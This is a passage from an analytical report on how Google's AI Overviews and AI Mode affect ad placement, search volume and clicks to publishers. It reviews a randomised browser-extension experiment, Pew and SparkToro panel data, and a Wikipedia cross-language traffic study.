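Two facts count against a more plausible commercial explanation, that Google expands Overviews mainly because it can sell ads inside them. Google doesn't show ads inside Overviews on finance, although it can place them above or below. And between 2024 and 2025, when the United States was the only country with ads inside Overviews, the share of queries with an Overview grew by 60% there but by 73% to 82% in Mexico, Indonesia, Japan and Brazil. It grew more slowly in India and the United Kingdom. These figures cover all of Aral and colleagues' queries, few of which were about shopping, so they don't rule out a commercial motive for the queries that earn Google the most.

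None of these studies compares queries that differ in the price of an ad click but are otherwise alike. Transactional queries tend to be short and are rarely phrased as questions, and both features make an Overview less likely. A better audit would match queries by length and wording, then check whether the price of a click still affected how often an Overview appeared.

### Ads in and around AI Overviews

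Google can place ads above, below or inside an AI Overview. Ads above and below can appear in every market that has Overviews. Ads inside them run in English in 12 countries, including the United States, India and Australia, and Google excludes sensitive subjects such as alcohol, gambling, healthcare and politics. The same ad cannot appear both inside an Overview and above or below it, according to a Google representative quoted by Search Engine Roundtable in May 2025.

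An ad inside an Overview has to match both the query and the generated text. Google's example is the query "why is my pool green and how do I clean it". The query isn't directly commercial, but the Overview may suggest vacuuming the pool, and Google can then show an ad for pool vacuum cleaners. Few advertisers would have targeted this query without the Overview. Showing ads on such queries raises the share of searches that show ads, which is one factor in the revenue product.

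The matching rule also gives Google a reason to prefer answers that mention products. If the Overview had recommended only a brush the owner already had, there would have been less to sell. The help page provides no evidence that Google adjusts its answers for this reason.

Ads in Google's AI Overviews come from advertisers' existing search and shopping campaigns, if those campaigns use certain automated targeting. Advertisers can't choose to appear only in Overviews, and they can't opt out of them. Google doesn't report results for these ads separately, so advertisers can't tell how many of their ad clicks came from an Overview.

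Xu and colleagues found that only 164 (2.16%) of the 7,583 pages with an Overview also had a Google search ad. On 39 of these 164 pages, an ad appeared above the Overview, and none had one inside it. The rate would probably be much higher for commercial queries, which were rare in their sample.

They concluded that Overviews add to Google's ad inventory rather than replace it. Their data can't establish this because they recorded ads only on pages with an Overview, so they couldn't compare those pages with what the same queries would have carried without one. An audit also can't measure whether people still clicked the ads.

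### Ads in AI Mode

AI Mode has no list of ordinary links for ads to appear above, so Google has had to develop new positions for them. The dates in the table come from Google, the marketing news site PPC Land, and *Advertisers in 10 more countries can't opt out of Google's AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google launches ads inside AI Overviews on phones in the US |
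| May 2025 | Google extends them to desktop computers and announces tests in AI Mode |
| December 2025 | Ads inside AI Overviews reach 11 more countries |
| February 2026 | Google formally introduces shopping ads for AI Mode |
| March 2026 | Observers first see sponsored shop listings inside AI Mode's product panels |
| May 2026 | Google announces tests of two ad formats that include AI-written text |
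| October 2026 | AI Mode ads expand to 10 more countries, and US users can see them after follow-up questions |

Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) describes the two formats from May. A Conversational Discovery ad responds to the user's specific question. For example, someone who wants their home to smell like a spa might see an ad that Google's Gemini model has written to fit that request. A Highlighted Answer appears within a list of recommendations, such as language apps for a trip. Both carry a "Sponsored" label and an explanation of the product by Gemini. Google calls this explanation "independent", but it is part of a paid ad.

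Highlighted Answers resemble the generative ads discussed earlier, which become part of the answer. Users rely on the label to know that an advertiser paid for one item on the list. When ads appear in a separate block, a user who overlooks the label can still notice their different position and design.

When Google announced the October expansion, it said that click-through rates in AI Mode were already similar for sponsored and organic product listings. It presented this as a sign that people find the ads relevant, but similar rates could also mean that some people don't notice which listings are ads. In *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*, Schwartz (2026) doubted that text ads would do as well as the product listings, which have pictures.

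*Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) describes a November test in which Schwartz asked AI Mode which foldable phone to buy. AI Mode listed five phones, compared them in a table and asked whether Schwartz had an iPhone or an Android phone. Four sponsored product cards appeared below. Schwartz replied that they loved iPhones and asked whether Apple's folding phone needed a case. AI Mode strongly recommended one, and four more sponsored cards appeared, now including cases. Schwartz also saw ads after the third and fourth follow-up questions. One person's session is too little evidence to tell how often this happens, and Google has not published a figure.

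Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode With Four Ads*, found up to four ads in a single AI Mode response, though four was already the usual maximum at the top of ordinary results. Google had said on an earnings call that it would show more ads in AI Mode, more often. It has a reason to do so because it earns less from ads there.

### Prompts to ask another question

AI Mode's question about the user's current phone invites another turn, as does the follow-up box under an AI Overview, which leads into AI Mode. Users who keep their search history can also resume an earlier conversation, according to Google's help page. Each of these features makes it easier to continue than to start again elsewhere.

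Ads on follow-up answers change how much each additional answer is worth to Google. Suppose an answer costs 1 cent to generate, and ads bring in an average of 3 cents whenever they appear. If only the first answer carries ads, a conversation with four answers earns 3 cents and costs 4, a loss of 1 cent. With ads under every answer, it earns 12 cents, a profit of 8, because each follow-up answer now makes 2 cents instead of losing 1. These figures are invented, but they show why the October 2026 change matters more than the number of ads on any one page.

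Google introduced follow-up questions long before it announced ads for them, so immediate revenue from those ads can't have been the reason for the original design, though Google may have expected to sell them later. Letting people continue can also be useful, since knowing which phone someone has could rule out most of the options and save them several searches. But the same prompt could prolong a conversation with someone who already had enough information. The number of messages goes up in both cases, while the time spent could rise or fall.

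Dan Taylor, Google's vice president of global ads, said that ads shown too early in a conversation feel "intrusive" and create "a trust problem", according to PPC Land. If people find later ads more acceptable, Google has a further reason to keep the conversation going. But Google doesn't always wait, since the first ads in Schwartz's test appeared under the first answer.

### Ads in ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity

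OpenAI places ads below ChatGPT's answers for some users of its free and cheaper plans. It labels the ads, separates them visually from the answer and says they don't influence it, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). A Highlighted Answer is less clearly separated because it appears among the recommendations. Microsoft sells ads in Copilot more like Google does, since both companies draw on existing advertising campaigns and have no separate auction for AI answers. The paper found no publicly documented system in which advertisers bid to have sponsored content inserted into the generated text.

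In late 2024, the AI search company Perplexity began testing sponsored follow-up questions, which its model answered when a user clicked on them. It later moved away from advertising out of concern for users' trust. OpenAI met resistance when it showed paying ChatGPT subscribers suggestions that looked like promotions for companies such as Peloton and Target. It switched the suggestions off, according to PYMNTS's *Google Wants Ads to Talk Back in AI Search*.

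In its January 2026 advertising principles, OpenAI said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. This addresses the worry that ads would lead it to prolong conversations. Outsiders would find the claim hard to verify, and it does not rule out optimising for other targets, such as the number of messages or how often people return. Google's help page on ads in Overviews and its May 2026 announcement contain no comparable commitment, although Google may have made one elsewhere.

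### Inferring motives from placement

An ad's position shows where a company can earn money, but rarely why it designed the page that way. A pool vacuum ad below advice to vacuum the pool is profitable, but it may also be what the user needs next, so a search engine designed only for relevance might put it in the same place. The 2019 emails were stronger evidence of motive because executives wrote down their reasons, including some they didn't want staff to hear.

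Google plans to bring AI Mode ads to Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom by the end of 2026, which would allow a better test than a single snapshot. Researchers could run the same commercial queries there before and after the launch, and in similar countries without ads, as Aral and colleagues did for Overviews. They could count how often an answer recommends a product or ends with a question. If both became more common only where ads had arrived, revenue would be a more likely explanation. Google might also have improved the product in those countries at the same time, so its records of why it approved each change would still be the most direct evidence.

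## The randomised field experiment on Google's AI Overviews

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) hid AI Overviews from some real users, chosen at random, and left them in place for others. They measured organic clicks, ad clicks and the number of searches. Their experiment can show how people respond to an Overview, which audits can't. Simply comparing real searches with and without an Overview could mislead, because Google decides which queries get one. Someone who asks when Lincoln was born, for example, may click on nothing even if no summary appears.

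Agarwal works at the Indian School of Business and Sen at Carnegie Mellon University. They released a first draft in April 2026 and a revised version in June, which has slightly different figures and some additional tests.

### Hiding summaries in people's own browsers

In January 2026, Agarwal and Sen recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only desktop browser. They installed a browser extension and received a bonus for keeping it for two weeks. The extension recorded which pages they visited, what Google showed them and what they clicked.

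Agarwal and Sen used the extension to check that each person's previous 20 days of browsing included at least 10 visits to Google, 25 different websites and 10 active days, so that they could exclude people who used their computers mainly for paid surveys. Of the 3,710 people who began the screening survey, 1,065 took part in the experiment, according to PPC Land. Agarwal and Sen also left out 19 people who rated search results for Google, because these raters would not search like ordinary users.

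The extension assigned each participant at random to one of three groups:

- 396 people saw Google as usual, including any Overviews.
- 374 people saw the usual results page with Overviews hidden.
- 295 people went to AI Mode whenever they searched.

When Google sent someone in the hidden group a page with an Overview, the extension removed the Overview, moved the other results up and recorded that Google had included one. Agarwal and Sen could therefore compare the two groups on searches where Google had supplied an Overview, even though only the normal group saw it. Google included Overviews on 43% of searches in the normal group and 41% in the hidden group, or about 42% overall.

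The first two groups made 70,132 searches in two weeks. On the 58% of searches where Google would not have shown an Overview, the extension changed nothing, so the groups should have behaved alike. A large difference on those searches would have suggested that one group tended to click more anyway, or that the extension had unintended effects.

Hiding the Overviews could have slowed the page and so reduced searching. PPC Land reports average loading times of 2.02 seconds in the hidden group and 1.97 seconds in the normal group. The 50-millisecond difference is not statistically significant, and Brutlag reported no effect from a delay of that length, the shortest in those tests. More than 95% of people in both groups either noticed no change to their search page or weren't sure. Sen told Radsch (2026, *No Cure Without Evidence?*) that only one participant guessed the study was about AI Overviews.

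### The loss of organic clicks

The table gives the April results for the first two groups.

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches with an Overview due** | | |
| Organic clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
| Ad clicks per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Clicks on other Google features per search | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| **Searches with no Overview due** | | |
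| Organic clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Zero-click searches | 50% | 47% |
| Ad clicks per search | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Clicks on other Google features per search | 0.13 | 0.12 |

AI Overviews reduced organic clicks by 38% on the searches where they appeared. On searches that the extension did not change, no difference was statistically significant.

Agarwal and Sen counted a search as zero-click if it led to no organic click, even if the user clicked an ad. Of every 100 searches with an Overview, 72 were zero-click, but about 54 of those would have been zero-click without it, so the Overview accounts for the other 18. Overviews therefore did not cause most of the zero-click searches in the normal group, even on pages that had one.

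Across all searches, including those that would not have triggered an Overview, people who could see Overviews made 0.52 organic clicks per search, about 19% fewer than the 0.64 made by people whose Overviews were hidden. The true effect may be a little smaller, because roughly a sixth of the gap comes from searches on which the extension changed nothing and the group with hidden Overviews happened to click slightly more. Without that part, the drop is about 16%.

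Clicks per search can mislead if Overviews change how often people search, so Agarwal and Sen also calculated totals for the 713 people in the first two groups who took part for the full two weeks.

| Organic clicks | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per search, Overview due | 0.38 | 0.61 | 38% |
| Per search, all searches | 0.52 | 0.64 | 19% |
| Per person in two weeks, Overview due | 16.0 | 23.5 | 32% |
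| Per person in two weeks, all searches | 51.4 | 60.1 | 15% |

The reductions per person are smaller because the normal group made about 5% more searches, possibly by chance. The 32% figure also has a wide margin of error, from about 18% to 42%. Even an 18% reduction would be a serious loss for a website that depends on these searches.

The June revision uses 68,089 searches by the same two groups. On searches that would normally trigger an Overview, users made 0.37 organic clicks per search with Overviews and 0.62 without, and the zero-click rates were 73% and 54%. Most coverage quotes the relative changes, which are 39.8% fewer organic clicks and 34.5% more zero-click searches. The April figures were 38% and 33%. Both versions' percentages cover only searches that would trigger an Overview, so the drop in Google's total traffic to websites can't be read from them. The 34.5% increase is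 relative to the 54% rate without Overviews and amounts to about 19 percentage points.

### Which searches and links lost clicks

More than 80% of the Overviews were at the very top of the page. In those searches, people made 0.32 organic clicks per search with the Overview and 0.60 without it. When the Overview was further down, it made almost no difference to organic clicks (0.68 per search with it and 0.69 without).

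This suggests that moving Overviews down the page would bring back many of the lost clicks, but Agarwal and Sen didn't randomise their position. Google may place Overviews lower when people are looking for a particular website and would ignore a summary wherever it appeared. A better test would show the same Overview at the top for some users and below the first few links for others.

The first organic result lost the most clicks. When an Overview appeared at the top of the page, it received 0.12 clicks per search instead of 0.23. The second result received 0.04 instead of 0.09, and the third 0.02 instead of 0.05. Even these high-ranking results each lost about half of their clicks or slightly more.

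Overviews mostly affected informational queries. In the June revision, hiding them added 0.26 clicks per informational search but had no statistically significant effect on navigational or transactional queries, which were much rarer in the sample. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, 53% of informational queries triggered Overviews, compared with 15% of navigational queries and 6% of transactional ones.

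Agarwal and Sen also checked whether the effect of hiding Overviews differed between groups of people. Hiding them added 0.32 clicks per search for people older than 37 and 0.18 for the rest. It added 0.28 for people comfortable with AI tools and 0.15 for those less comfortable. Gender, race and trust in AI made no clear difference. Testing five characteristics raises the chance that at least one apparent difference is a coincidence.

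Links inside the Overviews made up for little of the loss. Agarwal and Sen wrote in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, that these links produced about 8% of all clicks. That is about 3 clicks per 100 searches with an Overview, compared with about 1 per 100 visits in the browsing data that *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed. The experiment's count of organic clicks includes these links, so the ordinary results lost a larger share of their clicks than the headline figure. They received about 0.34 clicks per search instead of 0.62, a loss of roughly 45%.

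The UK's competition authority has proposed letting publishers keep their content out of Overviews. A publisher that opted out would lose few clicks from citations, but Google could still put an Overview based on other websites above its link. Agarwal and Sen therefore doubt that an opt-out alone would restore much traffic.

### Whether the lost clicks were worth having

Reid, the head of Google Search, has said that Overviews mainly remove "bounce clicks", in which a person opens a page and quickly leaves. If so, publishers would lose visits but few interested readers. The June revision tests this by comparing what people in the two groups did after clicking.

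About 40% of the hidden group's clicks were additional, meaning they would not have happened with Overviews. These clicks were probably not mostly bounces, since that should have made the hidden group's visits look worse on average, and they didn't. In both groups, about 18% of visits ended within 10 seconds without further activity, and about 4 in 10 same-tab clicks led back to the results page. Time spent on the websites was also similar.

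If the additional clicks had been twice as likely to bounce as the others, the hidden group's bounce rate would have been about 25% (0.6 × 18 + 0.4 × 36). The two groups' similar bounce rates therefore count against a strong version of Google's claim. A smaller difference in quality could still exist, because the test compares averages across all clicks and can't isolate the visits that an Overview would have prevented.

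Google may also define quality differently. In Seufert's podcast *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Sen said that the researchers couldn't see purchases, and that their sample contained too few clicks on Overview links to study separately. People who click through from an Overview might be more likely to buy something even if they don't stay on the page any longer.

### What the experiment says about query volume

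The revised paper's abstract reports that Overviews had no effect on "overall search frequency" (quoted in the announcement of a seminar by Agarwal, 2026, *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*). The April data are too imprecise to support such a firm conclusion.

In the normal group, people who stayed for the full two weeks made an average of 98.06 searches. Hiding Overviews changed this by −5.05, with a standard error of 8.57. The standard error indicates how much the estimate would typically vary if the researchers repeated the experiment with different people. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

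**−5.05 ± 1.96 × 8.57 = −21.8 to +11.7 searches**

Showing Overviews has the opposite effect to hiding them, so it could have reduced searches by up to 11.7 per person or increased them by up to 21.8, a range of about −12% to +22% relative to 98.06. The best single estimate is an increase of about 5%, but the data are also compatible with no change or a moderate fall.

Google has claimed a rise of about 10% in the kinds of query that show Overviews. Those made up about 42% of searches in this experiment, so a 10% rise in them would add about 4% to the total, or roughly 4 searches per person in two weeks. That is less than half the standard error. An experiment of this design would need about 24,000 people, instead of 713, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The 1.5% to 2% growth in US queries that Reid described in court would be even harder to detect.

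The 5% estimate may also be unreliable because the two groups already differed before the experiment. In the preceding 20 days, the normal group averaged 243 visits to Google pages and the hidden group 219, about 10% fewer. A difference of that size can easily arise by chance, but it means the hidden group might have searched less anyway. Adjusting for people's earlier searching could shift the estimate and would probably narrow the interval, because people who search a lot one week tend to do so the next.

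In *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), a plan registered before the experiment, the main outcomes were clicks, time on the results page, scrolling and time on the websites. The experiment was not designed to measure query volume. Agarwal and Sen calculated that 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks, and they had almost three times as many.

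Two weeks is also a short time to detect a change in how often people return to a search engine. Such a change emerged slowly even in Microsoft's much larger test of a worse ranking, so an effect of Overviews on return visits could take months to appear.

This uncertainty matters more for conclusions about Google's revenue than for those about website traffic. The number of organic clicks per person already includes those from any additional searches, and it was still clearly lower with Overviews.

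### Ad clicks

The same caution applies to the result for ad clicks. Both groups averaged 0.02 ad clicks per search that would normally show an Overview, and the April draft reports the difference as 0.00. Because that figure is rounded, the actual difference could be almost 0.005, or about a quarter of 0.02.

The researchers also had few ad clicks to compare. About 29,400 searches were due to show an Overview, so at 0.02 ad clicks per search, the two groups together made roughly 590. With about 295 clicks in each group, chance could produce a difference of 16%. The range of chance differences is probably wider, because a few people who often click on ads can shift a group's average. Agarwal and Sen acknowledge that they measured ad clicks less precisely than organic clicks and might have missed small effects.

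An effect as large as Overviews halving ad clicks seems unlikely, but a change of 10% in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

Transactional queries, which advertisers value most, made up only 12% of the sample. Only 6% of those were due to show an Overview, or fewer than 500 of the 68,089 searches in the June revision. The steady ad clicks therefore mostly show that Overviews did not greatly change the small number of ad clicks on informational queries.

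Like Google's own experiments on ad load, this one can't measure any effect on the price of ads.

### Satisfaction without a summary

After the two weeks, Agarwal and Sen surveyed participants, asking them to rate Google on a five-point scale. People who had seen Overviews and people who hadn't gave almost identical average ratings, of about 4, for overall satisfaction, the quality of information and how easily they found it. More than 90% of the participants who were still active responded. They had already received their bonus, so they had no financial reason to please the researchers.

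Radsch, who directs a centre for media and digital governance at the Open Markets Institute, took this as evidence that Overviews give users nothing. The survey doesn't establish that. Agarwal told Seufert that an Overview might make searching slightly more convenient in a way people wouldn't remember two weeks later. The hidden group made about 7.6 more organic clicks per person on searches that would normally show an Overview. If each visit took one minute, the extra clicks would add less than eight minutes over two weeks. Few people would notice that, but it would add up to a lot of time across all of Google's users.

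Agarwal also suggested that people read an Overview because it is the first thing they see, and are just as happy with the links when it is absent. This fits the survey and the finding on position. If so, Google could make Overviews less prominent without reducing users' satisfaction much.

But satisfaction ratings don't measure speed or accuracy, since someone may be content with a wrong answer or give the same rating to a search that took twice as long. Agarwal and Sen registered time on the results page as an outcome in advance, but their April draft reports no result for it. Even that measure would leave out the time people spent reading the websites they opened.

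### The AI Mode group

The third group had a much more noticeable change, and many of its members dropped out. Some uninstalled the extension. Others installed a second one that added "udm=14" to their searches, which makes Google show a plain page of web links. Agarwal and Sen counted both actions as leaving the experiment. They treated the results for this group as exploratory because the people who stayed may have differed from those who left.

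Participants who stayed made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.52 in the normal group, and 70% of their searches were zero-click, compared with 60%. The researchers counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, however many follow-up questions it contained. This tends to raise clicks per search, so the gap would be larger if every message counted separately. But the dropouts could have widened the gap, if people who particularly wanted links were the first to leave.

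Counting each conversation as one search also makes query volume hard to compare. The AI Mode group made 12,507 searches, or about 42 per person, while the other two groups averaged about 91. This difference is partly due to people leaving early and partly due to counting follow-up questions as part of the original search, so it doesn't show that AI Mode halves the number of searches.

Average ratings in the AI Mode group were about 2.9 for satisfaction and for quality of information, and 3.2 for ease. They would probably have been lower if the people who left had answered. The drop shows that the survey could detect a large change in experience, which makes the similar ratings in the other two groups more informative. It is weaker evidence about people who choose AI Mode, because the extension sent participants there for every search, even when they only wanted to find a familiar website.

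### A second experiment with similar results

In August 2026, Stephanie Wang and colleagues released another preregistered experiment on Google Search, with 1,100 participants. Removing both AI Overviews and AI Mode raised the share of searches with a click to an outside website by 8.8 percentage points, according to Lazuk's (2026) summary, *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"*. In Agarwal and Sen's April data, hiding Overviews raised it by 10 points, from 40% to 50% of all searches. Because two research teams got similar results from separate groups of people, the fall in organic clicks is much less likely to have been a fluke.

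The results for AI Mode differ more. Making people use it lowered the click-through rate by 18.8 points in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but by only about 10 points in Agarwal and Sen's. Differences in who dropped out or how the researchers counted a search could explain some of this gap. Satisfaction and trust fell in Wang and colleagues' experiment too, and participants complained that it was hard to reach particular websites.

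Wang and colleagues also found that participants in AI Mode had fewer search sessions and made no more searches per session, so they probably made fewer searches. Use of rival search engines rose by 11.2 percentage points, so some of the missing searches may have gone to Bing, DuckDuckGo or Yahoo. Each session lasted longer, but because there were fewer sessions, total search time could have gone up or down.

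*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) studied AI answers in a different kind of search, that of a news archive. Readers who saw AI answers in the search results made more follow-up searches than a control group who did not, and opened more of the cited articles, but they opened fewer of the ordinary results and browsed less elsewhere on the site. They stayed on the archive's site whichever article they opened. On Google, a follow-up search keeps the person on Google's pages, and a publisher benefits only if that search eventually leads to a click.

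### How far the results apply

Everyone in Agarwal and Sen's experiment was a paid volunteer in the United States who used Chrome on a desktop computer and let researchers track their browsing. Random assignment makes the comparison between the groups fair, but the volunteers may click more or less than other Google users. Radsch expects the losses to be worse on phones, which is plausible because an Overview fills more of a small screen, but the experiment didn't test this.

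Two weeks may also be too short to capture lasting habits, though most Americans were already familiar with Overviews by January 2026. After the first two weeks, the researchers swapped the normal and hidden groups. Organic clicks fell among people who now saw Overviews and rose among people who no longer did, so a lasting difference between the original groups is unlikely to explain the results. About 60% of participants had kept the extension, so this second comparison covers a more selected group.

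Sen told Seufert that the effect could grow or shrink over time. People might learn to scroll past Overviews, which would return some clicks to websites, or Google might make search more like AI Mode, which would take more away. Google has already tried to make the links in Overviews more prominent. *The AI Overview Just Swallowed the SERP* reports that since late August 2026, some Overviews have opened in full as soon as the page loads. In January, users had to click a "show more" button to read a whole Overview.

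Google does not appear to have replied to the experiment directly. In August 2025, Reid wrote that total organic clicks from Google to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year and that Google was sending more "quality clicks", meaning visits in which people don't quickly return to the results (Business Today, *Google denies AI Overviews are cutting website traffic in new report*, 2025). According to PPC Land, Google had also dismissed a Pew Research Center study of clicks for using a "skewed queryset". A similar objection could reasonably be made to Agarwal and Sen's sample, but it would not explain the large difference in behaviour between two groups randomly chosen from that sample.

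Reid's statement about total clicks and the experiment's findings could both be true. Google compared one year with the previous one, when Overviews already existed, while Agarwal and Sen compared people who saw Overviews with similar people who didn't see them during the same period. Total clicks could stay level if people searched more for other reasons, though offsetting a 19% fall in clicks per search would take about 23% more searches. Google could settle much of this by publishing the results of its own experiments, which could include phones and enough people to measure small changes in searches and ad clicks.

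## Browsing panels and website traffic before and after AI Overviews

Agarwal and Sen's experiment followed about a thousand volunteers for two weeks. Records of everyday browsing and website visits cover far more people, over months or years. But these people were not randomly assigned to search with or without Overviews, so researchers need another way to estimate what would have happened without Overviews. Most of this evidence measures organic clicks and the referral traffic they produce, and some also provides information about the number of searches.

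### What a panel of users did after a search

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) compares what people did after seeing Google results with and without an AI summary. In March 2025, 900 US adults let software record their browsing for Pew, a US survey organisation. They belonged to a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits by sampling home addresses, so they should resemble the general population more closely than people who sign up for paid research. The participants visited Google results pages 91,121 times and made 68,879 distinct queries. Pew later ran each query again and found an AI summary for 18% of them.

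| Next action | Pages with a summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | |
| Ended their browsing | 26% | 16% |
| Searched Google again or went to a site not linked on the page | about 65% | about 69% |

Pew's researchers tested whether the kinds of query that get summaries explain the difference in clicks, using a regression in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. The model works with the odds of a click, which are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

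**log(odds of a click) = the person's own baseline + effect of a summary + effects of the query's wording**

The regression uses a separate baseline for each person because some people click much more than others. Its wording variables are the query's length, whether it starts with a question word, and whether it contains both a noun and a verb. For a very short query that is not a question, the summary's coefficient is −0.68, so the odds of a click with a summary are about 0.51 times the odds without one (e^−0.68). The raw percentages give almost the same odds ratio (8/92 divided by 15/85 is 0.49). The odds of ending the session are about 1.6 times as high with a summary.

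The difference in clicks between searches with and without an AI summary is smaller for longer queries. For a ten-word question with a noun and a verb, the odds of a click are only about 21% lower with a summary, based on the published coefficients. Of the adjustments used to calculate that figure, only the one for query length is clearly distinguishable from chance.

The model does not account for what the person was looking for. "Lincoln birthday" and "Lincoln dealership" have the same length and form, but someone searching for the dealership is much more likely to need a website. If Google shows summaries more often for queries like the first, some of the gap would exist even without the summaries. The researchers therefore make no causal claim.

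Another weakness is that Pew collected the results pages in April for searches people had made in March. Some searches that had a summary in March may not have had one in April, and vice versa. Random errors of this kind make the difference between searches with and without a summary look smaller. The two accounts of the study also give different collection dates, 7–17 April and 10–11 April.

Pew also used the April pages to determine what counted as a click. If someone clicked a news story that had dropped off the page by April, Pew would have recorded them as leaving Google for an unrelated site. This may partly explain why Pew's click rates are so low. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 28% of searches with an Overview led to a click on an ordinary result or a link in the Overview. In Pew's data, about 9% of visits to pages with a summary did (8% on ordinary results and 1% on sources in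 the summary).

The relative difference is similar, though. That 9% is 40% less than the 15% for pages without a summary, and the experiment found a 38% reduction. The close match is partly luck, since Pew's two main weaknesses probably bias its estimate in opposite directions.

The figures on ending a session are harder to interpret because Pew counted a session as over when someone left the browser for at least five seconds. That person might have found a complete answer, given up, or opened a message on their phone.

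### What zero-click counts include

The best-known zero-click figures come from SparkToro, which sells audience research. It uses clickstream data, records of the pages that members of a large panel visit. In the first four months of 2026, 68.01% of US Google searches ended without a click, according to Search Engine Land's *Google zero-click searches hit 68% in early 2026*. The table's 2016 figure comes from Stan Ventures' *68% of Google Searches Now End Without a Single Click* (2026), and the other earlier figures come from the Search Engine Land article and Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand*.

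| Period | Searches without a click |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 45% |
| 2019 | 49% |
| 2020 | 64.82% |
| 2024 | 58.5% or 60.45% |
| January–April 2026 | 68.01% |

Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, so they can't have caused the rise from 45% to 49%, or the much higher figure for 2020. Rank My Business (2026) points out that SparkToro has used data from Jumpshot, Datos and Similarweb at different times, so the series isn't a consistent measurement. The share apparently fell by about five points between 2020 and 2024, even though search engines were answering more questions on the page. A change of data source could easily have caused that fall, and could also account for some of the rise since.

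Search Engine Land's numbers give two different zero-click shares for 2024. It reports that the share of zero-click searches rose by 7.56 percentage points from 60.45%, but also that the share of searches with a click fell by 9.51 points. The second change implies a 2024 zero-click share of 58.5%, which is the figure SparkToro published at the time.

SparkToro counts clicks on organic results, ads, and Google's own sites, such as YouTube or Maps, but doesn't count a further Google search as a click. The 68% therefore includes searches that lead to another search as well as those that end there. Stan Ventures puts these at 29% and 39% of all searches, respectively.

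Most of the recent rise in zero-click searches seems to come from people searching again. The share of searches that led to another search grew by 7.2 points between 2024 and 2026, according to SparkToro's *In 2026, Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026). If both increases use the same baseline, searches that ended without a click or another search account for only 0.4 to 2.3 points of the rise.

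The zero-click share of searches can rise because people search more, even if websites lose no visits. Suppose a person used to make two searches to choose a tent and then clicked on a shop. Half of those searches were zero-click. If the person now makes three searches and clicks on the same shop, two-thirds are zero-click, but the shop still gets one visit.

Websites may well have lost visits too, but showing this requires a count of clicks. In early 2026, every 1,000 US searches produced 232 clicks to what SparkToro calls the open web, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Traffic To Open Web Drops To 23%, Data Shows*. Other clicks went to ads and Google's own sites.

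SparkToro also found a large rise in ad clicks since 2024. It warns that an unusually high share of its 2024 panel used ad blockers, so the true rise was probably smaller. AI Mode contributed little to these changes, because only 0.34% of searches led to it between January and April 2026.

Panel data on chatbot adoption are also hard to interpret. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, used US browsing records from the measurement firm Comscore for 2019 to 2024. They found that people visited more different websites and briefly searched more after they started using chatbots. Padilla and colleagues, who also used Comscore data, found that people searched less. Both teams had to compare people who chose to use a chatbot with people who hadn't yet, and adopters may have had new projects that would have changed their browsing anyway.

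### Wikipedia in different languages

A website's records show how many visits come from search engines, but visits can fall for many reasons. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) separated the effect of Overviews from some other causes by comparing Wikipedia articles with their versions in other languages.

About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, where AI Overviews launched in May 2024. Readers of the German and French editions live mostly in European countries that did not have Overviews by default that year. A difference-in-differences design can therefore compare changes in readership across the language versions of the same article. If interest in the subject fades, all versions should lose readers, so a larger fall in English could be due to Overviews.

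Wikipedia publishes the number of visits each article receives from search engines each month. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used these counts for December 2023 to December 2024, with about 500,000 English–German pairs of articles and 531,000 English–French pairs. The average English article in the German comparison had 4,222 visits a month before the launch and 3,559 afterwards. The German versions went from 624 to 557. The estimate is the ratio of the two changes:

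**(3,559 / 4,222) / (557 / 624) − 1 ≈ −5.5%**

| English compared with | Change in English visits | Change in the other language | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | −15.7% | −10.8% | −5.45% |
| French | −15.8% | −11.5% | −4.82% |
| Japanese (to July 2024) | −15.2% | +1.5% | −16.53% |

The regression gives the same relative changes, with a margin of error. For the German comparison, the 95% confidence interval is a fall of between about 3.3% and about 7.6%.

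English visits fell by about 15% in all three comparisons, so the estimate depends on how much of that fall would have happened anyway. German and French traffic suggest that about two-thirds of it would have, while Japanese traffic suggests that none would have. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan have sensible reasons for relying on German and French. The Japanese edition has a very different audience, and Overviews reached Japan in August 2024, which leaves only three months to compare.

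Their work was cited in May 2026 in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) as evidence of a loss of about 15%. The October version of the cited work puts the loss at about 5%.

The design assumes that English traffic would have kept pace with traffic in the other language if Google had not launched Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found no steady drift between traffic in the two languages in the five months before the launch. They also found no significant effect when they tested a false launch date of March 2024.

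They also tested how much unrelated change would undermine the result. The German estimate stays clearly negative if, without the launch, the gap between the languages would have moved in any month by at most 40% of its largest monthly movement before the launch. For French the limit is 35%. They consider this robust, but the margin is moderate, because a movement half as large as that earlier one would exceed both limits.

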